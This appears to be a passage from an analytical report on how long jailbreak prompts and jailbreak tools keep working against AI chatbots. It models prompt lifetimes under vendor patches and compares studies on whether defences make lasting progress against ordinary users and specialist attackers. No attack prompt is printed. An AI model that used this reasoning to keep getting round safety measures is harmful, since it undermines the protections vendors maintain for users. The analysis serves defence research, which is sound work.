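The tool lasts 24 days on average, less than either figure alone. The chance that it still works after *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/24), or 75% after a week, 37% after 24 days and 8% after 60. Half of all such tools would fail within 17 days. A few would last for months, and people would remember and recommend those.

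Patches would cause 60% of the first failures and page changes the other 40%. If the page code could repair itself perfectly, the tool's average life would rise only from 24 days to 40, because patches would still break the prompt. Keeping the old page code but finding a prompt that lasted 120 days would also raise the average to 40 days. Fixing the tool quickly may help more than either change. If each repair took eight days on average, the tool would work three quarters of the time for as long as the developer kept repairing it.

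A real tool would not fail so regularly. Vendors often make several changes at once when they release a new model, so a page redesign could arrive on the same day as a patch. If every page change in the example came with a patch, the tool would last 40 days, because the page changes would never break it sooner. Vendors probably also patch a prompt faster once it becomes popular, so its risk would rise over time instead of staying constant.

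The same arithmetic can make a jailbreak idea look more durable than any prompt based on it. If six variants of a prompt each last 40 days, and each replaces the previous one as soon as it fails, together they cover 240 days. Someone who timed the idea would report eight months, but a user who kept pasting the first version would have seen it fail after 40 days.

### Steady progress or endless repair

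Creo and colleagues argue from real conversations that defenders are steadily winning. In the one collection with dates over a long enough period, the toxicity of users' messages hardly changed, but the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, when OpenAI updated its models. The improvement mostly lasted. By their measure, ignoring ties, a reply from after the change was less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time. They conclude that vendors can catch up with ordinary users, whose attempts aren't becoming more sophisticated.

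However, Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the studies measured different things, since an update can make a chatbot less abusive without making it less willing to explain fraud. Creo and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence of progress on offensive language than of progress against jailbreaks in general.

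Steady progress does explain why old texts fail. It fits the collapse of the forum prompts in November 2023, the tiny success rates of fixed templates in Franco's test and the zeros that FAR.AI recorded for two models. It also explains why the institute's experts needed more hours to break the best-defended models on biological requests. If each fix only opened another hole, finding the next one should have taken them about as long as before.

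The other reading is that developers will have to keep repairing their models indefinitely. Davies expects dedicated attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods, because the institute's own team has done so each time the defences improved. This explains why several groups can jailbreak a new model within a day of its release, why Mindgard's technique repeatedly worked again after small changes, and why the institute has jailbroken every system it has tested. Steady progress alone also doesn't explain the results for Fable 5.1, which did worse than its predecessor on persuasion but better on some requests that endanger children.

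Creo and colleagues and Davies disagree less than they seem to, because they observed different people. Most users in the large chat collections type whatever occurs to them, while the institute employs specialists whose job is to find new attacks. Defences can get ahead of ordinary users without ever getting ahead of the specialists. Creo and colleagues call the balance they observed fragile, because ordinary users could copy an expert's method.

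The evidence suggests that protection has improved at the vendors that invest most, in the subjects they protect most. Almost everywhere else, it suggests endless repair without lasting progress. Progress won't necessarily continue on its own, since the gains so far have come from effort that a vendor could reduce or direct elsewhere. Repeating the same expert test on each new model from the same company would help to show whether repairs bring lasting protection. They would be doing so if experts needed more hours to break each new model even as attackers' tools improved. If the hours levelled off, vendors would be putting in more effort each year to maintain the same level of protection.
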